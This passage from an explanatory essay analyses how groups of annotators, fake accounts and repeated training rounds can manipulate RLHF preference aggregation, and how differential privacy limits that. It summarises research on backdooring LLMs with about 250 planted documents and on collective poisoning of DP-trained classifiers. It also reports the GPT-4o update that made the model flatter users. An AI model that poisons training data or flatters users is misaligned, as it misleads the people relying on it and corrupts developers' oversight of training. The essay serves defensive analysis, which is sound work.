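Differential privacy limits groups as well as individuals. If k people change their reports, the probability of any outcome changes by a factor of at most e^(kε), the formula that made small panels so unresponsive. The cap on what each member of the group can gain is therefore the single-person cap with kε in place of ε:

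g = (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^(kε) + 1).

With ε = 0.01, it grows like this:

| People who lie together (k) | kε | Cap on each member's gain, g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.99 |

The cap grows in proportion to the group size k while k is far below 1/ε, which is 100 here. The protection weakens as k approaches 1/ε, and with 500 people the cap rules out almost nothing. Pai and Roth use 2kε, a simpler but looser limit that already reaches 1 with 50 people.

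McSherry and Talwar present this as a strength and call private mechanisms "automatically resilient to coalitions". The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to a group or what its members want. The limit also covers bribery. If an outsider pays ten annotators to lie, the resulting change in the model can't be worth more than 0.05 to her, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Noisy training usually gives only (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and the small allowance δ also grows with the group. Each extra person multiplies the current allowance by e^ε and adds δ. With δ = 0.00001, 100 people at ε = 0.01 have a total allowance of 0.0017, which hardly matters. Ten people at ε = 1 have an allowance of 0.13, in addition to a multiplicative factor of 22,000.

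### Rules that stop one liar but not two

By contrast, Pai and Roth point out that exactly strategyproof rules in general offer no guarantee against collusion. The question-by-question vote is an example. Suppose three annotators decide by majority whether a chatbot should use bullet points in recipes and whether it should cite sources in news summaries.

| | Bullet points in recipes | Sources in news summaries |
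|---|---|---|
| First annotator | for, worth 5 to her | against, worth 1 |
| Second annotator | against, worth 1 | for, worth 5 |
| Third annotator | against, worth 1 | against, worth 1 |

If everyone is honest, both proposals fail by two votes to one. But if the first annotator falsely votes for sources and the second falsely votes for bullet points, both proposals pass. Each of these two annotators gains 5 from one proposal and loses 1 from the other. Neither could have gained by lying alone, since a single false vote would pass only the proposal the liar opposes. The third annotator loses 2, so the trade raises the total benefit to the three annotators, but it would lower that total if she lost more than 8.

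Payments that make honesty optimal for each person can fail in the same way. Under the VCG scheme, each person pays for the loss her report causes the others. With 4 brevity annotators and 4 caution annotators, the honest totals are 4 for a and 3 for b. If three brevity annotators claim that a is worth 0 and b is worth 1, the totals become 2.5 and 3.75, so b wins. Because b would still win if any one of the three were removed, none of them pays anything, and each gains 1/4.

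*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) looks for voting rules that resist the manipulations a group could easily recognise as worthwhile, rather than all group manipulations. With three or more voters and three or more options, no rule that always elects a majority's first choice meets this weaker standard, except possibly with four voters and three options. A rule based only on voters' first choices must make one voter a dictator to meet the standard for groups of every size.

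### The same lie told 251 times

In the group of 500 brevity annotators and 500 caution annotators, a has 500 points and b has 375. Each brevity annotator who reports (1, −1) lowers a's total by half a point. The table shows the effect as more of them tell this lie.

| Liars | Total for a | Winner under the adding-up rule | Chance of b at ε = 0.1 | Chance of b at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | a | 0.002 | 0.35 |
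| 10 | 495 | a | 0.002 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 450 | a | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 251 | 374.5 | b | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 350 | b | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 250 | b | 0.998 | 0.65 |

Without noise, 251 liars reverse the result, and all 500 brevity annotators gain 1/4, including those who told the truth. With the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1, the same 251 lies raise b's chance from 0.002 to about 0.51. Ten lies barely change it.

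At ε = 0.1, a's lead of 125 in the honest totals, rather than privacy, limits the smaller groups' influence. The formal cap for 100 people is practically 1, yet 100 liars raise b's chance by only two percentage points. If the honest totals had been nearly level, the same 100 lies would have raised b's chance from about 50% to 92%. At ε = 0.01, the noise limits even the full group of 500, but only by making the honest result unreliable too.

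A group of annotators must be the right size for lying to pay, and its members must also keep lying. Suppose each brevity annotator again has $1,000 at stake, and 251 of them have agreed to lie at ε = 0.1. Their plan is worth about $126 to each. But a member who quietly reports the truth gives up only about $1.60, because the other 250 still lie. If the developer dismisses annotators for suspicious answers, she may prefer to tell the truth and let the others lie. The plan fails if enough members reason this way, but they have no reason to do so if lying has no downside for them.

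### How large must a group be?

The 251 liars are a quarter of the whole group, but a much smaller share is enough in a close vote. If n other annotators each choose between two responses by tossing a coin, one response will typically lead by about √n votes. A block of people who all vote for the same response decides the result if the block is larger than that lead, so its power depends on how its size compares with √n.

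| Size of the block | With 10,000 others | With a million others | Chance that the block decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × √n | 10 | 100 | 8% |
| √n | 100 | 1,000 | 68% |
| 2 × √n | 200 | 2,000 | 95% |
| 3 × √n | 300 | 3,000 | 99.7% |

For a million annotators, √n is 1,000, or 0.1% of the group. For 1,000 annotators, it is about 32, or 3%. A conspiracy in a larger pool therefore needs more members, but they make up a smaller share of the pool.

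Xia and Conitzer, in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (2008), proved a result of this kind for a broad class of voting rules. Under these rules, each vote adds to a set of scores, and the outcome depends only on the order of the final scores. If the number of manipulators grows more slowly than √n, where n is the number of voters, the chance that they can manipulate a random election falls towards zero. For example, with about 32 manipulators among a million voters, the chance is of the order of 3%, ignoring constants. If their number grows faster than √n, they can almost certainly make any possible winner win, even if their share of the electorate shrinks towards zero.

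Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, studied groups of exactly c·√n people. They showed that the group's power rises smoothly with c, so there is no size at which it suddenly appears. They make four assumptions:

- The number of options stays fixed as the number of voters grows.
- The rule treats all voters equally.
- Each vote is an independent draw from the same distribution, in which every ranking has some chance.
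- Every option keeps a real chance of winning, however many people vote.

Their guarantee for large groups is loose. With three options and all rankings equally likely, their formula gives 464·√n as enough people to control the result with 95% certainty. In an electorate of a million, that is 464,000 people, or nearly half.

Simulations suggest that far fewer people are enough to change the result. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) tested a rule that repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. A coalition of about √n people could make a randomly chosen candidate win about half of the time, and the transition from failure to success didn't become sharper as the electorate grew.

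Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, found how fast this power grows. For many common rules, including the Borda count, the chance that some group of B people can profitably manipulate a close kind of election with n voters is of order B/√n, until it levels off. Among a million voters, each extra manipulator therefore adds about a tenth of a percentage point, ignoring constants. Lifting the last-placed option to the top is harder. Under rules like the Borda count, the chance that a group can do this is of order (B/√n)^(m − 1), where m is the number of options. If B is a tenth of √n, that is about 1 in 100 with three options and 1 in a billion with ten.

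For annotators, the assumptions about how people vote matter more than the choice of voting rule. If each of a million others prefers the first response with probability 52%, that response leads by about 40,000 votes. A block of 1,000 has practically no chance of overturning that lead, which would take about 40,000 people, or 4% of the group. Xia's theorems also cover this case, where the number needed grows in proportion to n.

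The running example shows both patterns. Suppose each of a million annotators has a 2/3 chance of being a brevity annotator, the mix at which a and b tie. If 1,000 brevity annotators lie, the chance that the adding-up rule picks b rises from 50% to about 92%. If the two types are instead equally common, it takes about 250,000 liars to swing the result to b.

In Roth's example of ε = 1/√n, ε is 0.001 for a million annotators, which caps the influence of a group of 1,000 at 0.46. The privacy guarantee starts to weaken at roughly the size where groups become powerful in close votes anyway. But it also limits smaller groups in an exact tie, where even one vote could decide the result if there were no noise.

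### Groups against private training

Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested how well a group can influence a model trained with DP-SGD, which clips each example's effect and adds noise during training. They simulated a collective that controls part of a classifier's training data and alters it so that the model learns to link a shared signal with a label the collective has chosen. They then added the signal to test examples and counted how often the model gave that label.

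They used values of ε from 1 to 15, with δ = 0.00001, and varied the share of the data that the collective controlled. On all four of their datasets, a smaller ε meant that the collective had to be larger to succeed almost every time. At ε = 1, the classifiers were also less accurate than without privacy on all four datasets, though only slightly so on the bank's records:

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy at ε = 15 | Accuracy at ε = 1 |
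|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | pictures of everyday objects | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Resume | IT skills in job applicants' CVs | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank Marketing | a bank's client records | 82% | 82% | 80% |

These figures use the middle of three clipping levels. Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm can't rely on differential privacy to block a collective without making its own model uncompetitive. The picture classifier's results support this well, but the digit classifier's support it less, since that model lost only five percentage points at ε = 1.

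The formal guarantee doesn't explain why the collectives needed more members. At ε = 1, the cap for ten people is already above 0.999, so almost any result is consistent with the guarantee. In practice, clipping and noise made the collective's task harder than the guarantee ensures. The paper's theorem doesn't explain this either, because it gives a minimum for the collective's success, not a maximum. It also assumes that the collective can adjust its data at every step of training, which favours the collective.

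Solanki and colleagues are mostly sympathetic to collectives. In one of their examples, job applicants work together to influence an automated system that judges their skills. From this point of view, privacy weakens people trying to correct a system that treats them badly. A private rule responds the same way to the same data, whether it comes from these people or from a group that wants to do harm.

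Privacy could also make people more willing to join a collective. In a simple model, Solanki and colleagues assume that a smaller ε makes a collective harder to assemble but reduces the harm members can expect if their data leaks. The collective may then prefer a moderate ε to a very large one. They chose the model's numbers arbitrarily, so it illustrates the trade-off without estimating it. They studied only classifiers, and leave open whether a collective would do better to alter preference data or the data used earlier in training.

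### Why 250 documents are not 250 annotators

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the idea that more data always dilutes a small group's influence. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training text to create a backdoor, so that the models would behave normally until a trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

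With 250 planted documents, the backdoor worked about equally well in models of every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text made up 0.00016% of the largest model's data. The attack failed with 100 documents. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to refuse harmful requests, the number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

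This is a problem for the third premise of the large-population argument, that any one report's influence shrinks towards zero as the number of reports grows. Here, a fixed amount of bad data kept its effect while the amount of clean data grew more than twentyfold.

But documents don't correspond to annotators, since one person can write all 250 documents and one annotator can supply 500 labels. More importantly, the clean text in these experiments didn't cover what to do after the trigger phrase, so it didn't contradict the planted documents. In the running example, by contrast, 500 caution annotators give their view on the same choice that the brevity annotators want to change. A group of annotators is more like the 250 documents if it cares about something that no one else labels, such as answers in Icelandic or a rare turn of phrase.

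The experiments also didn't involve comparisons between responses. Souly and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr (2023), who introduced backdoors during RLHF, but their own tests don't show how many false comparisons that would take or whether the number stays constant.

Weng and colleagues prove that the harm from corrupted preference labels grows with their share of the data, not their number. Their upper bound on how far the trained model falls short has two parts. One shrinks as labels accumulate, and the other is proportional to α, the corrupted share. If 1% of labels are corrupt, the second part is about 0.01, leaving out a factor for how well the data cover good responses. The best earlier bound used √α instead, which gives 0.1. Adding honest labels reduces the second part only by lowering the corrupted share.

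The two findings are compatible because Weng and colleagues measure the model's average quality over all prompts. A backdoor hardly changes that average, since almost no prompts contain the trigger, but it completely changes the few responses the attacker cares about. So an annotator who wants every answer to be briefer needs a large share of the labels, while one who wants an unusual response to a single unusual prompt might need only a fixed number.

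### One person with many accounts

One person with fake accounts can have a group's influence without persuading anyone, keeping a secret among many people or worrying about defectors. She can also add reports to the total, whereas a group of existing annotators can only change its own reports.

Suppose a brevity annotator adds fake accounts to the group of 500 annotators of each type, and each account reports (1, −1). Each account adds 3/4 to b's total and nothing to a's. Overcoming a's lead of 125 points takes 167 fake accounts, compared with 251 existing annotators telling the same lie. At ε = 0.1, the 167 accounts raise b's chance of being chosen to about 50%.

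She doesn't have to misstate her preferences. If every fake account reports her true weights, (1, 0), each adds a quarter of a point to b's lead, and 501 accounts are enough. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because it ensures only that nobody gains by changing what an account reports. The question-by-question vote between a and b starts as a tie, so one extra account decides it.

Fake accounts can also shift a median, even though medians resist exaggeration. If 600 annotators want a caution level of 8 and 401 want a level of 2, the median is 8. If one of the 401 adds 200 accounts reporting 2, the median drops to 2. Random dictatorship is less vulnerable, because each extra account adds only its own chance of selection. With 167 fake accounts among 1,167, the rule would follow one of them about 14% of the time.

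Xia's upper limit of order B/√n also applies to people who add votes, so in a close contest the number of fake accounts needed to affect the result is again around √n. A thousand real annotators would each have to agree to lie, whereas the effort needed to create a thousand fake accounts depends on how carefully the developer checks identities. A thousand accounts take 1,000 hours if each requires an hour of work on an entry test, but very little time if each requires only an email address.

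### People who misreport alike without a plan

A training rule depends only on the reports, so the bound for k people holds whether they conspired or are strangers who happen to exaggerate in the same way. Shared motives unrelated to the model, such as saving effort, can also produce the same pattern of reports.

The effect of misreports depends on whether they are correlated. Suppose each of the 500 brevity annotators independently has a 10% chance of reporting (1, −1). About 50 will do so, give or take 7, and a keeps a lead of about 100 points. The number of liars will almost never reach the 251 needed for b to win. Now suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that a popular online post persuades all 500 to report (1, −1). The average number of liars is still 50, but b now wins one time in ten under the adding-up rule.

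Shared habits among annotators undermine the reassurance from the √n results, which assume independent votes. They also weaken the argument that liars can't find a near-tie, because people who share a habit don't need to look for one. Xia considers a related case in which an adversary can first alter a fixed share of the votes, however small. The chance that a coalition can then sway the result no longer falls towards zero as n grows. This is a worst case, because the adversary sees the votes and picks the most damaging changes. Accidental habits would usually do less harm.

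Annotators can also give the same false reports because somebody tells them to. Suppose a staffing agency supplies 250 of the 1,000 annotators, 125 of each type, and a manager instructs them all to favour brevity and mark down caution. If they all report (1, −1), the totals become 375 for a and about 469 for b. The manager has achieved what would otherwise take 251 willing brevity annotators, partly because her instruction removes the honest reports of 125 caution annotators. The annotators may gain nothing from the change and comply only to keep their jobs.

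### Has this happened?

None of these works documents a group of annotators steering a deployed model. Solanki and colleagues simulated their collectives, Souly and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves, and the voting results concern elections. Souly and colleagues note that companies often collect fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but they describe the feasibility of this as "less well studied". These works give good reason to think that a large enough group could succeed, but little direct evidence about how often anyone tries.

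A developer could look for such groups in her own data. If she assigns questions at random across several staffing agencies, their annotators should give broadly similar answers. A large gap between one agency and the rest would be worth investigating, although it could mean that the agency recruits in a region where people honestly prefer brief answers. Comparing agencies wouldn't reveal a campaign that reached annotators at every agency equally. To detect one, she could compare new answers with answers to the same questions from before the campaign began.

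## Does the argument survive repeated interaction with the model?

The argument so far assumes that each annotator reports once, before a single training run. But developers often retrain a model many times, and the same person may label answers for successive versions. She can then repeat a lie in every round, or lie early for its later effects.

### Fifty rounds of the same lie

Composition describes how privacy losses add up when a developer uses the same people's data several times. If each of T rounds is ε-private, together they are Tε-private. At ε = 0.1, 50 rounds give a total of 5 and a cap of g = 0.99, which rules out almost nothing. This assumes annotator-level privacy in each round. The total rises faster with label-level privacy.

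A better rule, called advanced composition, comes from Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, according to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022). Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, state it like this: T rounds that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (ε′, Tδ + δ′)-private, where

ε′ = ε · √(2T ln(1/δ′)) + Tε(e^ε − 1).

The developer can choose any δ′ between 0 and 1, but a smaller δ′ gives a larger ε′. When ε is small, the first term dominates, so the total grows roughly with √T instead of T.

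The growth is slower because each round adds fresh noise. Even a lie that pushes the model towards b in every round will fail in many of them by chance, so its effects partly cancel out.

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* derives the exact limit by showing that one procedure is the worst case for any number of rounds. When δ = 0, this procedure tosses one biased coin per round, and at ε = 0.1 the coin matches the annotator's report 52.5% of the time. Over 50 rounds, switching her report from a to b raises the chance that most tosses land on b from 31% to 58%, so her gain can't exceed 0.27.

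| Rule for 50 rounds | Total ε, at 0.1 per round | g | Total ε, at 0.01 per round | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Advanced composition, δ′ = 0.00001 | 3.9 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Exact limit | – | 0.27 | – | 0.03 |

Advanced composition does poorly at ε = 0.1 partly because δ′ is so small. A tiny δ′ makes sense for privacy because it can be the probability of exposing someone completely. For incentives, δ′ adds at most its own value to the gain from lying, so a larger δ′ is acceptable. Setting δ′ = 0.2 lowers the cap from 0.96 to 0.77.

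The exact limit also allows the same protection against lying with less randomness. To keep g at 0.05 over 50 rounds, simple addition requires ε = 0.002 per round, but the exact limit allows about 0.018. With 500 brevity annotators and 500 caution annotators, this larger ε lets the exponential mechanism pick a in 75% of rounds instead of 53%. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes work that tightens the limit further when each round changes the probability of outcomes by less than its ε would allow.

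These are caps, and the actual gain depends on whether the rounds are connected. In the near-tie of 667 brevity annotators and 334 caution annotators, an annotator gained 0.0016 by lying once under the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1. If the developer makes 50 unrelated choices like this and the annotator cares about their average, her gain is still 0.0016. But if the developer releases whichever behaviour won more of the 50 rounds, the small shifts accumulate, and lying in every round gains her about 0.009. This is nearly six times as much, though still far below the cap.

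### When early answers decide later questions

In online RLHF, as Wu and colleagues describe it, the developer repeatedly shows people two responses sampled from the current models, re-estimates the reward from all the answers so far, and updates the model. The updated model then supplies responses for the next comparison, so an annotator's early answers affect what everyone sees later.

Repeated interaction can reward lying even if each round is strategyproof. Pai and Roth note that exactly truthful rules may stop being truthful when a planner combines them. For example, suppose three annotators choose between responses x and y by majority vote, and then between the winner and z.

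| | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | x | y | z |
| Second annotator | y | z | x |
| Third annotator | z | x | y |

If everyone votes honestly, x beats y and then loses to z, the first annotator's last choice. If she instead votes for y in the first round, y wins and then beats z with the help of her honest vote. She gains because her first vote also determines which option is compared with z.

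One vote is unlikely to decide the first round if the group is large, but the group may be small at that stage. Suppose a developer uses 100 labels to choose between two styles, then another 9,900 to refine the winner. If opinion is evenly split, an annotator has about an 8% chance of deciding the first choice, compared with 0.8% if the developer had used all 10,000 labels for it. If the losing style never appears again, later annotators can't correct the mistake. Wu and colleagues' method uses a second model to explore less certain responses, which makes it less likely that a style is excluded this early.

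The privacy argument handles this problem better. Its composition rules are adaptive, so they hold even when each round depends on the results of earlier ones. If one annotator's data can change the probability of any result in each round by at most a factor of e^ε, the combined bound for all rounds also covers that annotator's influence on later questions. But the developer has to choose those questions using only the protected results. If the developer also looks at the real labels, the choice of questions needs its own privacy protection.

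For online training with randomized labels, Wu and colleagues prove that the model's total shortfall compared with the best model grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. However, their bound is about 270 times as large at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 1. They tested only the fixed-dataset version, so the online result is theoretical.

### When each model starts from the last

Repeated training can also magnify an annotator's influence through optimisation. One round multiplies the probability of a response with score r by e^(βr). If every round starts from the previous model and the scores stay the same, 50 rounds multiply the probability by e^(50βr), so 50 rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 50.

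In the earlier example with 1,000 annotators and an even split between a and b, a brevity annotator who exaggerated gained 0.0001 at β = 1. If she exaggerates in 50 such rounds, she gains about 0.005. Wu and colleagues avoid this build-up by measuring drift from the original model in every round, so β doesn't grow.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, study what happens if such a process never ends. In each round of the process they model, the owner of an AI model selects some of its outputs, using Bradley–Terry probabilities, and trains the next model on them. The public then selects among the new model's outputs by sharing or upvoting them, and the outputs it selects join the data for later rounds.

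The paper proves that the model eventually produces only those of the owner's favourite outputs that the public likes best. It also proves that honesty is weakly dominant for both parties, meaning that neither can get a better long-run result by lying, whatever the other reports.

This result is much narrower than it sounds. The owner effectively chooses first, and the public only breaks ties among the owner's favourites. Like the sole author of a constitution, the owner therefore has no reason to lie, and the public can't change which outputs it chooses from. The model treats the public as one person, so it doesn't show whether one of a million users could gain by lying. It also assumes that preferences never change, that each new model matches its training data perfectly, and that both parties care only about the final result. Falahati and colleagues say future work should include more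 parties and changing preferences.

The result also depends on the owner's priority. Suppose instead that each round multiplied an output's probability by e raised to the sum of the two parties' scores. The output with the highest total would eventually receive almost all the probability, as under the adding-up rule. If one party cares only about brevity and the other only about caution, a's total is 1/4 higher than b's when both are honest. Over 50 rounds, the ratio of a's probability to b's grows by a factor of about 270,000. If the brevity party reports (1, −1), the ratio of b's probability to a's grows by that factor instead.

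### Earning influence through reputation

Some systems give more weight to annotators whose past answers agreed with later evidence or with the majority. This can improve accuracy, but it also gives annotators a reason to manage their reputations.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a way of setting weights that keeps annotators honest. In each round, annotators report how likely it is that one response is better than another. The developer averages their reports using the current weights, trains the model, and learns from customers which response was actually better. She then multiplies each annotator's weight by

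1 − α × (average squared error of her reports),

where α is a small number that controls how fast weights change.

Hao and Duan assume that annotators want as much total weight as possible over all the rounds. If an annotator thinks there is a 70% chance that response b is better, reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30, so she loses less weight by reporting honestly.

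Their more recent *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* applies the same rule to questions whose answers a platform can check later, such as whether traffic was heavy or a radio channel was busy. It proves that two common alternatives aren't truthful. One estimates annotators' reliability from how well they agree with one another, so an annotator can raise her weight by following the majority. The other, called Hedge, multiplies weights by e^(−η × squared error), where η controls how fast they fall. With η = 1, someone who believes an event is 70% likely maximises her expected weight by reporting about 81%.

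The paper also shows that an annotator's best report stays close to her true belief when the checking is occasionally wrong. If the platform gets the answer wrong 5% of the time, her best report is at most five percentage points from what she believes. The paper also gives a truthful version for platforms that can ask only one person in each round.

Both papers measure success by regret, which is the total squared error of the combined reports minus that of the single best annotator in hindsight. They prove that regret under their rule grows no faster than √T over T rounds, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. With a simple average or a median, regret can grow in proportion to T, because neither method weights annotators by their past accuracy.

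The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. With N annotators over T rounds, the more recent paper's bound on regret is 3√(T ln N / 2). For five annotators and 50 weekly rounds, this allows an average regret of 0.38 per round, which is more than the 0.25 error of someone who always answers 50%. The bound falls to 0.05 per round only after about 2,900 rounds. Results in the simulations were better than the bound guarantees. With five simulated workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the total weight by round 500.

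That success is a problem for the large-population argument. A developer may have many annotators and still let one of them decide almost everything. In this simulation, even a completely wrong report reduces her weight by only about 5%. An annotator who cares about one particular question could answer honestly for 499 rounds and lie in the next. Hao and Duan's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes annotators care about having weight and not about what the model does with it.

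A developer could prevent this by capping each person's share of the weight, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat. She would also need a cap for privacy, because without one, a very influential annotator would force her to add much more noise.

Reputation also works badly when there is no correct answer. A brevity annotator honestly picks b over a 56% of the time, but if half of the customers are caution people, customers pick b only 47% of the time, so she keeps more weight by reporting 47%. Hao and Duan avoid this conflict by assuming that she expects customers to share her preference. If she knows that they don't, the rule rewards her for reporting what she thinks they prefer instead of her own preference.

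### When a user trains her own version

Personalisation is a more basic challenge to both arguments. If a chatbot learns from a user's ratings how to answer her, her feedback can strongly affect the answers she gets, even if it barely affects anyone else's. Ordinary differential privacy would prevent this by making her version of the chatbot almost independent of her feedback, which would defeat the purpose of personalisation.

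Kearns and colleagues introduced joint differential privacy, which Cummings and colleagues use for payments, to deal with situations like this. Let M(D)₋ᵢ be the outcomes for everyone except person i, and let D and D′ differ only in her report. The condition is that, for every person i and every set S of outcomes for the others,

Pr[M(D)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′)₋ᵢ ∈ S] + δ.

The condition puts no limit on her own outcome, and it holds even if the others all compare theirs.

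Pai and Roth illustrate the idea with a navigation service. A driver's route has to depend on her destination, so ordinary privacy is impossible. But if her report hardly affects other drivers' routes, she can't gain much by using it to steer them out of her way. And if the service picks the best route for her given everyone else's, she has no reason to ask for a different one.

The second condition is essential. Kearns and colleagues point out that joint privacy doesn't lead to honesty by itself, as ordinary privacy does. It works if the outcome is also an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no one could gain more than a small amount by choosing a different action while the others keep theirs. In their model, people can ignore the service's advice or refuse to use it. The proof considers both options:

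1. If someone joins but ignores the advice, she gains at most α, the amount allowed in the equilibrium (not the α that controls reputation weights).
2. If she refuses to join, the others' actions also change slightly, which can gain her at most another ε + δ.

Joining and following the advice is therefore optimal to within ε + δ + α if everyone else does the same. The proof assumes that the service can check reports, so people can stay out but not lie. Pai and Roth say the result also covers lies, with a limit of 2ε + α when δ is 0.

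Kearns and colleagues also show that the limit can shrink as the number of people grows. Suppose each person has two actions and can change anyone else's payoff by at most one divided by the number of people. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is then about 0.3 with 1,000 people and about 0.05 with a million.

The result applies to a personalised chatbot if each user gets the version she would choose for herself. Suppose the developer gives each user whichever of a and b suits her reported weights. A brevity user who reports (1, 0) gets b, her favourite, so lying can't improve her own version, and joint privacy limits what she could gain by influencing other users' versions.

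But developers may have reasons not to give users exactly what they want. Suppose the developer adds a user's own weights to three times the average of everyone else's. If the others are split evenly between the two types, that average is (1/2, 1/2). For an honest brevity user, the sum is (5/2, 3/2), which makes a worth 2 and b worth 15/8, so she gets a. If she reports (1, −1) instead, the sum is (5/2, 1/2) and she gets b, a gain of 1/4.

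She gains this much whether there are a thousand users or a million. Joint differential privacy allows this because her lie affects only her own version of the model. Similarly, if a chatbot gives fewer warnings to users who say they are doctors, other users could gain by falsely saying so. To remove the incentive, the developer has to either let users choose their version openly or verify what they say about themselves, and neither is always possible or wise.

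### What repeated auctions suggest

Pai and Roth discuss a similar problem from economics, a model by Taylor (2004) in which shoppers buy from one firm and then from another. If the first firm can sell its records, careful shoppers buy less from it so that the second firm will offer them a lower price. Both firms may then prefer a rule that keeps the records private.

The same thing can happen in auctions. Suppose a seller auctions one item a day, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or a minimum price, whichever is higher. On any single day, it is optimal to bid what the item is worth to you. But if the seller sets tomorrow's minimum at 80% of today's highest bid, a patient bidder may do better by bidding low today.

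For example, a bidder with no rivals values each item at $10 and faces a minimum price of $5 today. If she bids $10, she pays $5 today and $8 tomorrow, for a total profit of $7. If she bids $5, she pays $5 today and $4 tomorrow, for a total profit of $11.

*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2018) uses differential privacy to limit how much today's bid affects later prices. If tomorrow's price is differentially private with ε = 0.1 and a bidder's profit tomorrow must be between $0 and $10, her bid today can raise her expected profit tomorrow by at most 50 cents. A low bid also risks losing today's item. If there is a 20% chance that a rival will bid $7, bidding $5 instead of her true value of $10 costs her an expected 60 cents today, so she does better to bid honestly.

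Their guarantees hold only if either no bidder takes part in more than a small share of the auctions or bidders care noticeably less about later profits than immediate ones. *Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees* (Abernethy, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) similarly combines privacy with auction design to learn what bidders will pay, while keeping honesty approximately optimal and revenue close to the best possible.

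A developer can apply the first condition by rotating annotators. Under the exact limit, someone who takes part in all 50 rounds at ε = 0.1 can gain at most 0.27. If she takes part in only five, the limit falls to 0.09, even though her answers may affect all the later rounds. Rotation works best when the developer has many suitable annotators.

The comparison has a weakness, because a bidder who lies today may lose an item she wants, while an annotator who lies today usually loses nothing. The annotator could therefore lie even for a very small future benefit.

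### When users' ratings changed ChatGPT

OpenAI has described a case in which user feedback seems to have made a deployed model worse. On 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The model had done well in standard evaluations and a small user trial, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

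Users may have rated answers highly because they enjoyed them. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that they were lying to change the model. Each person's influence was probably tiny, but many people's ratings leaned the same way.

Neither argument for honest feedback would prevent a model from learning to flatter its users. Suppose a million users choose between a flattering style and a frank one, and 55% honestly prefer flattery. The flattering style leads by 100,000 votes, so the exponential mechanism picks it almost every time, even at ε = 0.001. This would happen even though no single user could gain more than 0.0005 by lying.
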